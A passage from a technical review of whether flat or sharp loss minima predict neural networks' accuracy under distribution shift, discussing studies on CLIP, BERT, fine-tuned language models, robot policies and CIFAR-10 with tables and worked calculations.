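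Sharpness was uninformative on ImageNet itself, where tau ranged from −0.21 to 0.20 across 12 versions of the measure (worst-case or average-case, normalized or not, at three radii each). On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, 44 of the 48 values were negative, so flatter fine-tunes tended to do worse on images unlike the training data, often ranking much lower. For unnormalized sharpness on ImageNet-A, tau was −0.58, which means the flatter of two models was the less accurate one about 79% of the time.

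Models fine-tuned with higher learning rates also had higher error on the shifted sets, so the learning rate may be driving the correlation. Even so, the result is a problem for selecting fine-tuned models by sharpness, because practitioners usually produce candidates by varying settings like the learning rate.

### How much the radius and definition matter

The appendices test whether the conclusions depend on the version of sharpness used. The broad conclusion holds, since no version has a consistently positive correlation across the pools, but individual correlations are much less stable.

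For the CLIP models, normalized average-case sharpness has a tau of −0.36 on ImageNet-R at ρ = 0.001 and 0.26 at ρ = 0.004. On ImageNet-A, tau changes from −0.33 to 0.23 between the same two radii. For the vision transformers trained from scratch, unnormalized average-case sharpness has a tau of −0.40 on ImageNet-R at ρ = 0.05 and 0.26 at ρ = 0.2. Only the radius differs within each comparison, so a researcher who tried only one radius could have reported either a positive or a negative correlation.

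A larger radius reaches parts of the loss surface that curvature at the solution doesn't describe, so the ranking can change with the radius even when the measurements are correct. "Flatter" therefore has a fixed meaning only for a stated radius. Theory is little help in choosing a radius, because the bounds that involve sharpness are too loose at every radius to favor one.

The worst-case results for CLIP are steadier. All 24 values on the four shifted sets are negative, at all three radii and with or without normalization, but they range from −0.06 to −0.58.

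### BERT models that differ only in random seed

The image pools mix models with different training settings, any of which could affect sharpness and accuracy separately. The language experiment avoids this problem by using the 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI that McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The random seed changed only the initial classifier and the order of the training examples.

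Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs in the HANS test set that only swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak built-in preferences about language.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 of the models, chosen at random, on three parts of HANS in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcuts are to conclude that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second uses only words from the first (lexical overlap), is a continuous stretch of it (subsequence), or is a complete grammatical unit within it (constituent). The models differed most on the lexical-overlap part. The table shows tau between error and some of the sharpness measures.

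| Measure | ρ | Logit normalization | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.0005 | yes | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Worst-case | 0.0005 | no | 0.04 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Average-case | 0.2 | yes | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average-case | 0.2 | no | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0.16 |
| Average-case | 0.4 | no | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

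The paper's main text states that the correlation is weak and never exceeds 0.04. That limit holds only for the two worst-case rows, and it doesn't bound negative values. With average-case sharpness, the correlations range from −0.58 to 0.24. The correlation with error on lexical overlap was negative for all 12 versions of the sharpness measure, so sharper BERT models tended to resist the shortcut better.

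The correlation of −0.58 is about six standard errors from zero, too large to be chance among 50 independent runs. It would still be hard to use for prediction, because nothing in the training data indicates that sharper models do better on this task, and the correlation shrinks to −0.16 when the radius doubles. On the constituent part of HANS, the average-case correlation is positive, so the flatter models did slightly better there.

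A network can fit MNLI well either by reading the sentences grammatically or by using the word-overlap shortcut, so training doesn't reliably determine which one it learns, and MNLI accuracy doesn't show which one it learned. Worst-case sharpness doesn't show this either, and average-case sharpness is lower for models that do worse on lexical overlap.

Other features of the loss surface do distinguish the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who studied which of the 100 models are connected by paths of low loss. These connections split the models into essentially the same two groups as accuracy on lexical overlap does. The models that use grammar lie in a different basin from those that treat a sentence as a bag of words.

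So a solution's location can matter even when its sharpness predicts error poorly. The two basins may also explain the strong average-case correlation. If one basin is somewhat sharper than the other at a certain radius, 50 models will show a clear relation between sharpness and error. That relation would come from a single difference between the two basins, so there would be no reason to expect it in another task.

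Connectivity alone doesn't show which basin is better. Finding out still takes some labelled examples from outside the training distribution, though perhaps not many, since testing a few models could be enough to classify the others in their basin.

### Fine-tuned language models in 2026

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested flatness on much larger language models. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on four datasets drawn from Baseten customers' production tasks. They asked whether flatness helps predict a fine-tuned model's quality once its validation loss is known.

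They measure flatness by the trace of the Fisher information, a stand-in for the Hessian's trace, averaged over the trained weights. To estimate it, they sample a next word from the model, take the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights, and square the gradient's length. Each estimate averages 64 samples. The measure is neither adaptive nor logit-normalized, and it uses held-out rather than training examples.

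Across nine base models, before any fine-tuning, the rank correlation between trace and task quality was −0.90, so flatter models appeared to be far better. But the trace also correlated at −0.95 with the number of weights, and larger models are better at these tasks. After a correction for size, the correlation between trace and task quality weakened to about −0.15.

In their main test, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned 220 versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and trained either all the weights or only a small added set (LoRA). They scored each model with the evaluation built for its task, on 200 held-out examples from the same task as the training data, so the test is in-distribution.

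Validation loss ranked the models well by task quality, with Spearman correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 in the four combinations of model and tuning method. The trace had a weaker correlation in all four, and the correlation had the opposite sign for fully fine-tuned Llama.

The results favoured flatness more when the comparison was limited to pairs of models with validation losses within 0.01 of each other. The flatter model had the higher score in 57% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the combination. The best result was 17 of 22 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 120 tries if the pairs were independent. But several pairs can share a model, and this was the best of four groups, so the evidence is weaker than those odds.

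### Flatness and the abilities a model keeps

Fine-tuning on one task can damage abilities the model already had. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a benchmark of how well a model follows explicit instructions. The untuned 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78. In one case, Qwen3-8B fully fine-tuned on customer support scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. IFEval prompts differ from the fine-tuning data, so this is the part of the study closest to a test under distribution shift.

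Flatter fine-tunes kept more of this general ability. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison of two optimizers, the standard AdamW, which rescales the entries of a weight matrix one by one, and the newer Muon, which adjusts each matrix as a whole. For each of four datasets, O'Neill and colleagues took the Qwen3-8B model with the lowest validation loss under each optimizer. The Muon model had a smaller trace on all four datasets, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and its IFEval score was higher by 0.09 on average. The Muon and AdamW models scored about the same on the trained task.

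Across these eight models, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with IFEval, compared with −0.36 for validation loss. With only eight models, a correlation of −0.71 falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold, and the models are really four pairs. The optimizer also changes the size and direction of every update, so it may preserve general ability for reasons unrelated to curvature.

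A second comparison varied the number of epochs. With validation loss held fixed, models with a larger trace did slightly worse on IFEval (correlation −0.19) and better on the trained task (0.34). Flatter models here seem to have specialized less. If so, whether flatter is better depends on what the user wants the model to do.

This appears to conflict with the CLIP result. Fine-tuning can erode pretrained abilities in both settings, but the sharper CLIP models kept more of their robustness, while the flatter language models kept more of their instruction-following. The results can both be true because the studies used different measures and produced the variation among models in different ways. Together, they show that the flatter of two fine-tuned models does not always preserve more of what it learned in pretraining.

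### Robot models that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) studies a failure that appears after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations. A robot trained to pick up the cream cheese in a certain scene still picks it up there when told to pick up the butter.

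This resembles correlation shift. During fine-tuning, the scene alone is enough to predict the right action, but at test time the same scene comes with a different instruction. Unlike the network in Colored MNIST, which has no prior knowledge, the pretrained model can already interpret the new instruction.

Zhang and Bisk fine-tuned the model π0.5 in several ways on the same 40 simulated tasks. They tested it on three benchmarks that pair familiar scenes with new instructions, running each task 50 times. The table shows the success rates and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for the part of the network that produces movements. They use worst-case, non-adaptive sharpness, divided by one plus the loss and multiplied by 100.

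| Fine-tuning method | Sharpness | Largest eigenvalue | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.032 | 9.04 | 29.7 | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Lower learning rate | 0.022 | 9.04 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 48.5 |
| Lower learning rate + weight decay | 0.021 | 7.70 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| Lower learning rate + SWA | 0.015 | 7.52 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| Lower learning rate + SAM | 0.010 | 3.91 | 42.2 | 35.5 | 51.4 |
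| Lower learning rate + SWA + SAM | 0.012 | 3.98 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 53.3 |

The two SAM models are the flattest and have the highest success rates on all three benchmarks. Kendall's tau between sharpness and failure rate, calculated from the table, is 0.60 on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-CF and 0.87 on LangGap. A random ordering of six models would reach at least 0.60 about 7% of the time. On the tasks used for fine-tuning, all the models except LoRA scored within a point of one another, so the differences among them appear only under shift, as they did for BERT.

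SWA is an exception to the pattern. Adding it to the lower learning rate reduced sharpness by about a third, but success fell by 1.0 point on LIBERO-PRO and 2.1 points on LIBERO-CF, and rose by 1.9 points on LangGap. Much of the positive correlation therefore comes from SAM and LoRA, which are at the two ends of the table and differ from the other methods in more than flatness.

The size of SAM's benefit depends on the baseline. Zhang and Bisk report gains of 16, 13.7 and 28.7 points over the default fine-tuned model. Over a model fine-tuned at the same lower learning rate without SAM, the gains in their table are 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 points. These smaller gains better estimate what SAM adds.

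They also applied SAM separately to the vision, language and action parts of the network. In the default model, the action part was about six times as sharp as either of the others, so it would be the obvious target if local sharpness caused the failure. SAM made the action part flatter, but success on LIBERO-PRO stayed around 37%, about the same as with SAM on either of the other parts and below the 42.2% with SAM on the whole network.

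## Why the studies disagree: training settings, pretrained weights and the choice of measure

Many training settings change both a network's sharpness and its accuracy. If a setting makes networks flatter and more accurate in one pool but flatter and less accurate in another, the correlation between sharpness and error has opposite signs in the two pools, even if flatness itself has no effect. The learning rate is the best-documented example.

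### Sharpness and the learning rate

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the weights. Near a minimum with curvature h, the gradient is h times the distance from the minimum, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1 and every step moves the weights farther from the minimum. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 when η = 0.1, or below 200 when η = 0.01.

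Practitioners train on small batches and change the learning rate during training, so this limit isn't exact. But Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier studies of full-batch gradient descent, in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue became inversely proportional to the learning rate. A high learning rate therefore tends to flatten a network whether or not it improves accuracy.

Those studies measured ordinary curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran an experiment on small images to find out whether adaptive sharpness behaves the same way, and why sharpness had failed on their large transformers.

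### Four hundred networks on CIFAR-10

They considered three possible reasons for the failure. Earlier studies that favoured sharpness had used convolutional networks rather than transformers, small datasets rather than ImageNet, and networks that were close to a minimum, which large models often are not.

To test these reasons, they trained 200 ResNet-18s (small convolutional networks) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only the networks with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the radius of SAM (where zero is ordinary training), and the use of mixup and stronger data augmentation. They then measured sharpness using 12 definitions, at four radii each.

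Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness had a strong positive correlation with test error. Pooling networks with different settings largely removed this correlation. For worst-case adaptive sharpness, the pooled tau was 0.30 with logit normalization and −0.36 without it.

Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 8%, 9% and 10%. Three more, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. Kendall's tau between sharpness and error is 1 within each group but −0.2 over all six networks, because every augmented network is both sharper and more accurate than every unaugmented one.

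The table gives the range of tau between sharpness and test error over all versions of each type of measure, with 16 versions per row. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C.

| Networks | Type of sharpness | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | not adaptive | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| | adaptive | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.56 to 0.24 |
| | adaptive, logit-normalized | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.62 to 0.18 |
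| Vision transformer | not adaptive | −0.61 to −0.04 | −0.63 to −0.14 |
| | adaptive | −0.68 to −0.07 | −0.63 to 0.08 |
| | adaptive, logit-normalized | −0.44 to −0.11 | −0.52 to −0.11 |

For ResNets, the only type of sharpness measure that correlates positively and consistently with error is the one that does not correct for rescaling. Even its highest correlation, 0.30, means that the flatter of two networks had the lower error only 65% of the time. Adaptive sharpness is easier to justify in theory, but it did worse here.

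For ResNets, tau was lower on corrupted images than on clean ones for all 32 versions that were either non-adaptive or logit-normalized. The groups that were distinct on clean images overlapped on corrupted ones.

All 48 correlations between sharpness and error for the transformers on clean images were negative, so the flatter transformers tended to have higher error. Unlike the ResNets, the transformers showed no strong positive correlation within groups. Many transformers had the same test error even though their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

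Adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose for both architectures, most clearly within groups. This probably explains much of why it predicted test error within the ResNet groups. A high learning rate often improves a convolutional network trained from scratch, and when it does, any quantity that falls as the learning rate rises will appear to predict test error.

The same problem affects studies that vary more than the learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that a high learning rate helps mainly by adding noise to training, and that batch size and momentum control the same noise, as does weight decay in networks with normalization layers. A study that varies all of these may therefore mostly repeat one test of sharpness, even though it appears to run several independent ones.

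The learning rate can't explain every result, because average-case sharpness also correlated with error on HANS among BERT models that differed only in their random seed.

### What a high learning rate does to a pretrained model

Unlike a network that starts from random weights, a pretrained network has useful features that it can lose in fine-tuning. CLIP was pretrained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and its original features are more robust to distribution shift. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that fine-tuning with a small learning rate changes these features less. A small learning rate also leaves the model sharper, so this would explain why the sharper models did better on shifted data in the CLIP experiment.

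On this account, a high learning rate causes both the flatness and the loss of robust features, and the flatness itself does no harm. Consistent with this, MIRO and CLIPood, which both keep a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained state, did far better than ERM on DomainBed when starting from CLIP.

In the February version of *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the reversed correlation they found on PACS and VLCS. They conjecture that a pretrained model already lies in a broad flat region, and that adapting it well to a target domain may require a sharper, more specialized minimum inside that region. But the network in their experiment never trains on the target domain. Specializing would fit it more closely to the source domains, and it isn't clear why this should help on an unseen one.

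They suggest measuring flatness relative to the pretrained starting point. If this means subtracting the starting model's sharpness from that of each fine-tuned model, it can't correct the ranking, because all the models in a pool start from the same weights and the subtraction lowers every value by the same amount. Dividing by the starting sharpness wouldn't change the order either. A useful relative measure would have to depend on how far, or in which direction, each model moved.

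The two accounts make different predictions about distance from the pretrained weights. If lost features are the cause, the models that moved least should be the most robust, and sharpness should have little relation to robustness among models that moved equally far. If specialization is the cause, sharper models should still do better at equal distance. One could test this by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, saving the model at many points, and recording each saved model's distance, sharpness and accuracy on the target domain. Nakai and colleagues propose similar controlled experiments, which hold training error fixed and change one factor at a time.

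The PACS and VLCS results may have a simpler explanation than a special property of pretrained models. Nakai and colleagues compare sharpness with the generalization gap, not target error. A network that fits its training data better has a lower loss and probably a lower unnormalized sharpness, but its higher training accuracy also widens its gap. Among networks that differ in this way, the flatter ones would have larger gaps even if they had lower target error.

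### Why the right measure depends on the data

A measure of sharpness can also fail because it captures the wrong property for the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network, which predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where each coefficient β_i is the product of two weights, u_i·v_i.

Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit scale, and take half the squared error as the loss. At a minimum with zero loss, the Hessian then splits into one block per coefficient:

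[ v_i²  u_i v_i ]
[ u_i v_i  u_i² ]

The eigenvalues of this block are u_i² + v_i² and 0, so the measure needs an adaptive correction, as it did for a single two-weight network. Andriushchenko and colleagues choose a particular one, which scales the perturbation of u_i by √(|u_i|/|v_i|) and that of v_i by √(|v_i|/|u_i|). (The paper prints these factors the other way round, which wouldn't remove the dependence on scale.) Every entry of the block then has size |β_i|, and its eigenvalues are 2|β_i| and 0. Dropping the common factor ρ²,

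average-case sharpness = Σ_i |β_i|

worst-case sharpness = max_i |β_i|

The table compares a solution that uses one feature, with coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0), and one that uses all four equally, with coefficients (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). It also gives the values for the more common correction, which scales each perturbation by the size of the weight and so squares the coefficients.

| Coefficients | Average-case | Worst-case | Average-case, scaled by weight size | Worst-case, scaled by weight size |
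|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.25 |

The one-feature solution is flatter by average-case sharpness but sharper by worst-case sharpness. Which measure is more useful depends on how the data were generated. If only a few features matter, a small sum of coefficients is a good sign, so average-case sharpness is the better guide. If many features matter a little, worst-case sharpness is better because it favours evenly spread coefficients.

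Whether the two measures conflict also depends on the correction. When perturbations are scaled by weight size, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did in their experiments on real networks, both measures rank the four-feature solution as flatter. They can still disagree for other coefficients. For (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), the average-case value is 25 and the worst-case value is 6.25, so the four-feature solution is sharper than (4, 0, 0, 0) on average but flatter in the worst case.

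The assumption about the inputs is also an idealization. If it held exactly, only one set of coefficients would fit the data, so the two solutions couldn't both be minima. But the conflict also arises without it. One can choose three training examples, each a vector of length 1 and at right angles to the others, that both solutions fit exactly. With the first correction, average-case sharpness is then 2.1 for the one-feature solution and 4.5 for the other, while worst-case sharpness is 2.1 and 1.5, respectively.

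Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 features, 90% of them irrelevant, using different learning rates and starting weights. The corrected trace of the Hessian, which determines average-case sharpness, predicted test loss better than the uncorrected trace. Its tau with test loss was about 0.8, so it ordered about 90% of pairs of networks correctly. The corrected trace and the corrected largest eigenvalue could rank the networks in opposite orders.

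This is a favourable case for sharpness because the researchers knew which property of the solution mattered and the test data came from the training distribution. With a real image classifier, nobody knows which property to measure, and under distribution shift the best choice may depend on a target domain that is unavailable during training.

### Regularization that sharpens

Data augmentation, weight decay and SAM change what a network learns, and can make it more accurate while also raising or lowering its sharpness. Weight averaging is ambiguous in the same way, since it may raise accuracy by combining several models and flatten the minimum only as a by-product.

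Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams compared such methods by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in six ways, with ten random seeds each. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and received the training examples in the same order.

One of their sharpness measures is the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. Rescaling weights between layers doesn't affect it. The table gives this norm and the average accuracies, with training accuracy calculated as the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalization gap.

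| Training method | Fisher–Rao norm | Training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.032 | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Weight decay | 0.065 | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| SAM | 0.107 | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| Weight decay + SAM | 0.127 | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| Augmentation | 3.940 | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Augmentation + SAM | 5.571 | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% |

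The flattest networks were the least accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams believe that sharpness reflects the learned function, and they interpret the baseline's flatness as a sign that it learned a simpler function.

A less interesting explanation is that the measures depend on the network's confidence. For a two-class network whose correct logit leads the other by f, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)). If both logits are multiplied by a common factor, the loss falls at a rate of f/(1 + e^f) as that factor rises from 1. This rate is 0.14 for f = 3 and 0.00045 for f = 10, about 300 times smaller, although the network classifies both examples correctly. A network that is very confident on its training images therefore has a very small Fisher–Rao norm.

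The baseline was badly overconfident, with an average calibration error (the difference between its confidence and its accuracy on test images) of 0.186, compared with 0.014 for augmentation with SAM. None of the study's three sharpness measures normalizes the logits. In the ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet, logit normalization removed a similar negative correlation between worst-case sharpness and error, and it might do the same here.

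The effect of SAM's radius also suggests that the norm partly measures how well the network fits its training data.

| SAM radius | Fisher–Rao norm | Training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.032 | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| 0.0025 | 0.023 | 100% | 73.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.005 | 0.082 | 100% | 74.2% | 61.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.065 | 100% | 77.4% | 64.2% |
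| 0.05 | 0.107 | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.712 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.767 | 64.5% | 62.9% | 52.8% |

The norm increases about 80-fold between radii of 0.05 and 0.25, while training accuracy falls from 100% to 93.3%. The table doesn't support a general preference for sharper networks either, because the smallest radius gave a network both flatter and more accurate than the baseline, and the largest gave the sharpest network and the lowest accuracy.

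In another experiment, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, to make the function harder to learn. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 with no random labels to 283 when all were random. But they computed sharpness on the original, correctly labelled data, and a network trained on random labels gets most of those examples confidently wrong. Much of the rise probably reflects high loss on data the network wasn't trained to fit, rather than the shape of the minimum it reached.

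Because the seeds were matched, the changes in both accuracy and measured sharpness on CIFAR-10 can be attributed to regularization. This doesn't establish that sharpness affected accuracy, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams leave that question open. They also found that the batch size and learning rate could shift the sharpness of a whole set of networks, so pooling the sets could reverse a trend.

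### Augmentation that flattens

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about augmentation. They argue that it makes networks robust by flattening the minimum, provided some of the altered images are very close to the originals.

Yoo and Yoon start from the fact that a small change to the weights often has the same effect on the output as a small change to the input. Suppose a model predicts w·x with w = 2. Raising w by 0.05 adds 0.2 to the output at x = 4, the same as raising x by 0.1. At x = 1 it adds 0.05, the same as raising x by 0.025. So if the loss is low for every input within 0.1 of these two examples, it is also low on the examples themselves when w rises by 0.05. Yoo and Yoon prove a version of this for general networks, where the sizes of the matching changes depend on how sensitive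 the output is to the weights and to the input.

They then show that training with such an augmentation favours flatter minima in a limited sense. The sharpest solution that fits the augmented data perfectly is at least as flat as the sharpest one that fits the original data perfectly, but an individual network trained with augmentation could still be sharper than one trained without it. Their final result is a version of the SWAD bound and shares its weaknesses.

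Yoo and Yoon trained a WideResNet with five augmentation methods. AugMix and PixMix blend altered copies of the image or other pictures into the original. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use image-to-image networks to alter the picture. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 and the share of altered images within a distance of 0.5 of the original. Lower values of the three sharpness measures mean a flatter network.

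| Method | Share of images close to the original | Low-pass filter measure | Local sharpness | PAC-Bayes measure | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | | 2.37 | 8.98 | 179.9 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 1.87 | 8.35 | 155.7 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 1.67 | 7.95 | 151.2 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 1.40 | 8.00 | 136.1 | 35.1 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 2.38 | 13.49 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
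| StyleAug | 0% | 3.39 | 42.82 | 135.5 | 70.9 |

For two of the measures, flatter networks did clearly better on corrupted images. Kendall's tau between sharpness and error, calculated from the table, is 0.87 for the low-pass filter measure and 0.73 for local sharpness. For the PAC-Bayes measure it is −0.20, because DeepAugment has by far the lowest value and the second-highest error. Whether these six networks support the flatness account therefore depends on the measure.

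The share of nearby images predicts robustness less well than Yoo and Yoon suggest. PixMix produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix but had a much lower error. On PACS, StyleAug raised accuracy on unseen domains from 79.8% to 83.7%, the largest gain of the five methods, although it produced almost no nearby images. StyleAug changes the style of an image, which is also how the PACS domains differ, so the kind of change an augmentation makes may matter more than how close its images stay to the originals.

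The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams used only random rotations and crops as augmentation, and their architecture and sharpness measures differed from Yoo and Yoon's. One of their measures perturbs the weights by only 0.005 times SAM's radius. At that distance, an overconfident network's training loss of about 0.0001 may stay near zero, so the network counts as very flat. Yoo and Yoon chose measures that cover a neighbourhood over measures of curvature at a single point. A network could be flatter than other networks very close to the solution and sharper farther out.

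### Whether sharpness adds anything to in-distribution accuracy

Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy often rise together across models. A sharpness measure that predicts accuracy on ordinary test data will then usually predict some of the accuracy on shifted data too, even if it contains no information about the shift. To be useful, it has to predict OOD accuracy among models with similar in-distribution accuracy.

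Partial correlation is one way to check this. Write τ_so for the tau between sharpness and OOD error, τ_si for that between sharpness and in-distribution error, and τ_io for that between the two errors. The partial correlation between sharpness and OOD error is

(τ_so − τ_si·τ_io) / √((1 − τ_si²)(1 − τ_io²))

For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, logit-normalized worst-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius has a tau of 0.30 with clean error and 0.18 with corrupted error. If the tau between the two errors is 0.6, the partial correlation between sharpness and corrupted error, controlling for clean error, is zero, and if it is 0.8, the partial correlation is about −0.10. The positive correlation between sharpness and corrupted error could therefore arise entirely because both are correlated with clean error.

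In the fine-tuned CLIP models, by contrast, unnormalized worst-case sharpness has a tau of 0.20 with ImageNet error and −0.58 with ImageNet-A error. The product τ_si·τ_io is at most 0.20 in absolute value, so the partial correlation is clearly negative whatever the relation between the two errors. Sharpness therefore adds information that ImageNet accuracy lacks, but the flatter models tend to be less robust. That information probably comes from the learning rate, which a practitioner already knows.

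In-distribution accuracy was at least as informative as sharpness measures in the other studies that allow a comparison. Vedantam and colleagues found that, across 12,000 ERM models, adding sharpness to source validation error barely changed the prediction of target error. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams compared six training methods on CIFAR-10, and the Fisher–Rao norm ranked them in exactly the same order as clean test accuracy.

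Their results on TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, are an exception to the link between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. Augmentation raised clean accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.8%, but it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 28.3% to 34.5%. SAM alone raised clean accuracy to 53.7%, but its 29.0% accuracy on corrupted images wasn't statistically significantly different from the baseline. The augmented networks had a Fisher–Rao norm about 50 times that of the baseline, so the sharper networks again did better under corruption. Their training accuracy was also only about 71%, against nearly 100% for the baseline, so the norm may again reflect how well the networks fit the training data.
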